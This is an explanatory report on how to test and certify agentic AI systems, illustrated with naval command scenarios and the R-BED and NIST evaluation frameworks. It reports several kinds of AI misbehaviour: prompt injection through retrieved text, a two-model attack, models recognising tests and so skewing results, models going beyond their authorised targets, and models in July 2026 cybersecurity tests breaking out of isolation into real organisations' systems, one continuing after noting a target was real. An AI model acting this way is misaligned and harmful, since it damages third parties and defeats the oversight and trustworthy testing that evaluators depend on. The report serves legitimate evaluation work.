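In practice the steps are not independent, because each one uses what earlier steps produced. If each step fails on 1% of missions, they could all fail on the same missions, such as those with a poor radio link, and the agent would succeed on 99% of missions. If no two steps failed on the same mission, it would succeed on only 80%.

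That range applies only if the 99% was measured on complete missions. Testers who check one step at a time usually supply correct inputs and a short history, but in a real mission the history grows and small errors build up. Single-step tests can't show whether the agent will become less reliable late in a mission or repair its own errors. If success per step falls to 97% for the last ten steps, the agent completes only 67% of missions. If it instead repairs half of its errors before they matter, it completes about 90%.

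Testers therefore need to run whole missions and count each one as a demand. If an agent succeeds on 164 of 200 independent missions, they can claim with 95% confidence that it succeeds on at least 77% of missions of that kind. Tests of single steps can then help explain why the other 36 failed. Running 20 missions ten times each also gives 200 results, but these provide less evidence about new missions, for the same reason that images from one flight provide less evidence about other flights.

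### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Richard and colleagues examined 26 public documents on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mostly from US, British and NATO bodies. They extracted 240 testing practices and found that the practices rest on eight assumptions about the system under test, in four groups: that testers can specify the system, that it is stable, that they can judge it from its parts, and that people can supervise it. They argue that agents weaken all eight, and illustrate each with a fictional command scenario.

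Testers usually divide a system's behaviour into classes and try a few cases from each, as with the detector's 81 cells. In one scenario, an agent that recommends how to allocate forces proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the main force's screening unit an hour before the main force is committed. Both are unit reassignments, so testers might put them in one class and try only the harmless maintenance move. Listing every unit and data feed wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent can combine them into actions that nobody has listed.

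Testers also assume they know the inputs, but the agent that maintains the shipping picture selects its own. If it queries radar more often in fog and the picture gets worse, testers can't easily tell whether the fog or the choice of sources caused it. An enemy may also plant instructions in the text an agent retrieves, and the model may follow them. Checking an input's format doesn't rule this out.

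Certifiers assume a fixed set of connected systems. In a coalition scenario, another nation's agent joins the network with its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authority. The certified list of connections is immediately out of date, and it becomes less clear which nation is responsible for what.

One of three assumptions about stability is that repeated trials are independent samples of the same behaviour. But two staffs can give a planning agent the same problem and get different plans without either staff making a mistake.

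Test evidence can also stop being valid even though nobody has changed the system. The shipping agent passes observations and its own inferences to the next watch without marking which is which. After a month, its behaviour depends on stored material that didn't exist during the test. The software version is the same, so nothing prompts a retest. Engineers could freeze the memory, but then the agent couldn't hand over a current picture.

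The goal should also stay fixed. An agent that coordinates several levels of command may reorder their priorities because new intelligence has arrived, or because it has misinterpreted the commander's intent. The new priorities can look the same in both cases, and testers have no standard way to tell which has happened.

Engineers normally test components first and then focus on what combining them adds. In the planning scenario, the main agent delegates supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three subagents. Each returns a valid plan, but the plans assume different positions and timetables for the same forces, so the fault appears only when the main agent combines them. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, but less than 3% of the time with either model alone. The experiment didn't involve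 a command system, but it shows that two components can be much less safe together than their separate tests suggest.

The last assumption is that a human supervisor understands what the system is doing and has the authority and time to stop it. The force-allocation agent sets its own pace. If it makes 60 recommendations an hour and an officer needs two minutes to check each one, she can check only half of them. A rise in her approval rate could mean that the agent has improved or that she has stopped checking. Richard and colleagues therefore want forces to record how often officers reject recommendations, and why.

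These arguments rest mostly on reasoning about how agents work. Richard and colleagues did not test any agents, and classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. Some of the difficulties are familiar, since retraining and drift also make evidence about the detector go out of date. Memory makes this harder to manage because an agent may store something new every minute, whereas the navy can require a test before each retraining.

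### Narrower claims that evidence could support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods can't support a broad claim about how a whole agentic system will behave. They think testers could support several narrower claims if the methods mature.

One option is to limit the mission. The navy could claim only that the agent maintains the picture of surface vessels in one sea area, using named sources, and gives advice without issuing orders. Developers of self-driving cars similarly state the roads, weather and speeds their claims cover, and sample test scenarios from those conditions. Testers of the agent need a written operating envelope and trials of whole missions from across it. This is harder in war than on roads because an enemy will try to create conditions outside the envelope.

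To judge whether the whole chain of steps is correct, testers need a record of every query, tool call and stored item, and a standard for acceptable steps. They can write some of this standard as rules, for example that the agent must confirm a contact with a second source before labelling it hostile. Such a rule applies to every run, even if the agent words its reports differently each time.

Experts must judge the steps that no rule covers, which is slow. Another language model can judge them faster, but in the first benchmark that compared such judges with expert annotations, no judge did well on every type of task. In another study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised model judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues consider model-based judges better suited to exploring and sorting results than to certification.

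Constraints enforced at run time can have stronger evidence behind them. A separate program checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks any action that breaks a rule, such as moving a screening unit without the commander's approval. If this program is conventional software, engineers can apply formal methods to it. Testers can also force the agent to attempt forbidden actions. If the program blocks all of 59 independent attempts, they can claim with 95% confidence that it lets through fewer than 5% of such attempts. But the rules have to be precise, so "follow the commander's intent" cannot be one of them. An agent that breaks no rules can also still produce a bad plan.

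To measure variation between runs, testers repeat the same missions with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. Suppose ten runs of each of 20 missions produce 160 successes. The agent may have succeeded on eight of the ten runs of every mission, or on every run of 16 missions and no run of the other four. The success rate is 80% either way, but if testers pick one mission at random and run it three more times, the chance of three successes is about 51% in the first case and 80% in the second. In the second case, staff might also learn to recognise the four missions the agent fails, whereas in the first any run could fail.

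Testers can also use the measured variation between runs as a baseline for deciding whether a later change is real. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than this variation. After release, engineers can keep a frozen copy of the certified agent, with its original memory, and compare it with the deployed agent on a sample of live inputs.

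### Corrections and supervision

Testers have fewer ways to show that people can correct an agent. An officer may withdraw a false sighting after the agent has copied it into summaries, plans and other agents' memories. Researchers have proposed ways to trace and repair these copies, but the false sighting can still affect decisions until every copy is corrected. Nobody has established how large a change in an agent's behaviour should trigger a retest or a return to an earlier version.

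Richard and colleagues call supervision the largest gap, but they did not assess methods for testing it. Such tests require experiments with people and a stable baseline for the agent, because testers need to know how well the agent performs to judge whether an officer relies on it appropriately. Players in the Marvin game learned the error pattern only because it stayed the same for many rounds, but an agent's errors may change while the officer is still learning them.

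*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems in use, would credit human oversight only after a test with planted errors at a realistic workload. If the reviewer can't block or reverse an action, the claim of oversight fails. The navy could apply this test to the officer who gets 60 recommendations an hour. Without such a test, it can show that she was present but not that she would have caught an error.

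### Models that recognise a test

The detector processes an image the same way whether it comes from a test or a patrol, but a language model may pick up clues that a scenario is artificial, such as an implausible company name. If those clues lead it to behave better than it would in real use, the test results will be too optimistic.

Developers report on models' awareness of being tested in system cards, documents that describe a new model and its test results. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises the April 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity and found signs that it was treating the situation as a possible test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. In individual turns, the internal signs were clear 6.8% of the time and ambiguous 9.4% of the time. The model both showed clear internal signs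 and mentioned the possibility of a test in only 0.3% of turns, so testers who read only its output would have missed about 96% of the turns with clear signs.

Test results support weaker claims when a model recognises that it is being tested. If a model behaves well in all of 300 independent tests, testers can claim with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than 1% of such cases. If it recognised 29% of them as tests, and its behaviour in those does not indicate how it behaves in real use, only 213 tests count and the bound rises to 1.4%. The change is modest, but it assumes that researchers can detect recognition reliably and that the other 213 tests resemble real use. If the model recognises every test, more tests of the same kind provide no evidence about its behaviour in service.

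Later models may be closer to that case. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. Its internal activity also appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. It had earlier withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often recognised that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

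### The disclosures of July 2026

Two disclosures in July 2026 showed that testers can also be wrong about their own test conditions. On 21 July, OpenAI reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

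Anthropic's instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment. For much of each test, the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. This is the opposite of a model recognising that it is being tested, and it can do direct harm. One older model continued even after acknowledging in its written reasoning that a target was real, while the newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

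Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, relying on AI agents for the search. It later reported that it had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. In a later system card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain.

OpenAI built a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards used in service, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, did so 0% of the time. This is strong evidence of improvement on that test, but the percentage alone doesn't give a confidence bound. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and advises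 reading the result alongside the findings on test recognition and the limits of monitoring.

### Giving evidence an expiry date and an owner

Since an agent can change without an update, Richard and colleagues propose setting conditions under which evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the shipping agent, a named officer might have to repeat the whole-mission trials every three months, or sooner if the agent's behaviour moves outside the measured variation. If she can't, the navy would have to withdraw the agent or narrow its mission.

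R-BED turns this idea into a detailed record. For each piece of evidence, evaluators write down the claim, the exact configuration they tested, the conditions, the date, the owner and a date for review. They can add a fixed expiry date. They also list the components on which the evidence depends, such as the model, the tools or the memory, and how strongly it depends on each. When a component changes, they look up what to do:

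| Dependence on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Evidence is invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

The shipping agent's whole-mission trials depend critically on its language model, so a major new version would invalidate them. Evidence that a separate program blocks forbidden actions might depend on the model only peripherally, in which case a person would only need to confirm that the evidence still holds. The navy could then keep its claim about the blocking program while it repeats the whole-mission trials.

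An authorisation can't outlast the evidence behind it and, by default, lasts at most 90 days for systems that need the closest monitoring and 365 days for those that need the least. Srivastava describes these periods and the table as illustrative and did not derive them from data. Ninety days may be too long for an agent whose memory changes every hour and unnecessarily short for a blocking program that nobody has altered.

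The table also helps only if somebody notices the change. Badagi and colleagues point out that a cloud provider can update a model without telling the companies that use it. An agent's memory may also grow through thousands of small additions, each too minor to trigger a retest. R-BED does not model their combined effect, but it recommends that organisations set their own limit on accumulated changes. The navy would therefore still need to monitor the agent's behaviour, with the expiry date as a backstop.

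Nobody has shown that R-BED leads to better decisions. Srivastava demonstrates it on a fictional customer-service agent with invented test results, and lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including whether reviewers would reach the same judgements and whether teams could keep the records with acceptable effort. Dating evidence and recording what it depends on is still sensible, because it takes little work compared with repeating every test after every change.

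### The US standards institute's programme

In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the AI Technology Evaluation to test AI models independently (NIST, 2026). Outside organisations supply data and tasks, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models on data that their developers can't see, which protects against the leaks and overfitting described earlier. It plans to publish each score with a measure of uncertainty.

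NIST's evaluation programme began with three tests and results from one model, although the institute hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page lists the first tasks, which involve image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. These tasks do not test agents that use tools over many steps. In its *FAQs*, NIST warns that a result is not an endorsement and that people should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

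NIST is also drafting guidance for organisations that run their own tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gives preliminary practices for automated testing of language models and agents. In August, NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), open for comment until October. The draft sets out a four-stage method for designing evaluations around an organisation's own needs, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). In May, NIST (2026) presented early research on automated tools, called probes, that check agents' outputs and make them easier to trace. A navy could use this guidance to plan trials of its shipping agent, but it would have to supply its own missions, officers and standard for a correct picture.
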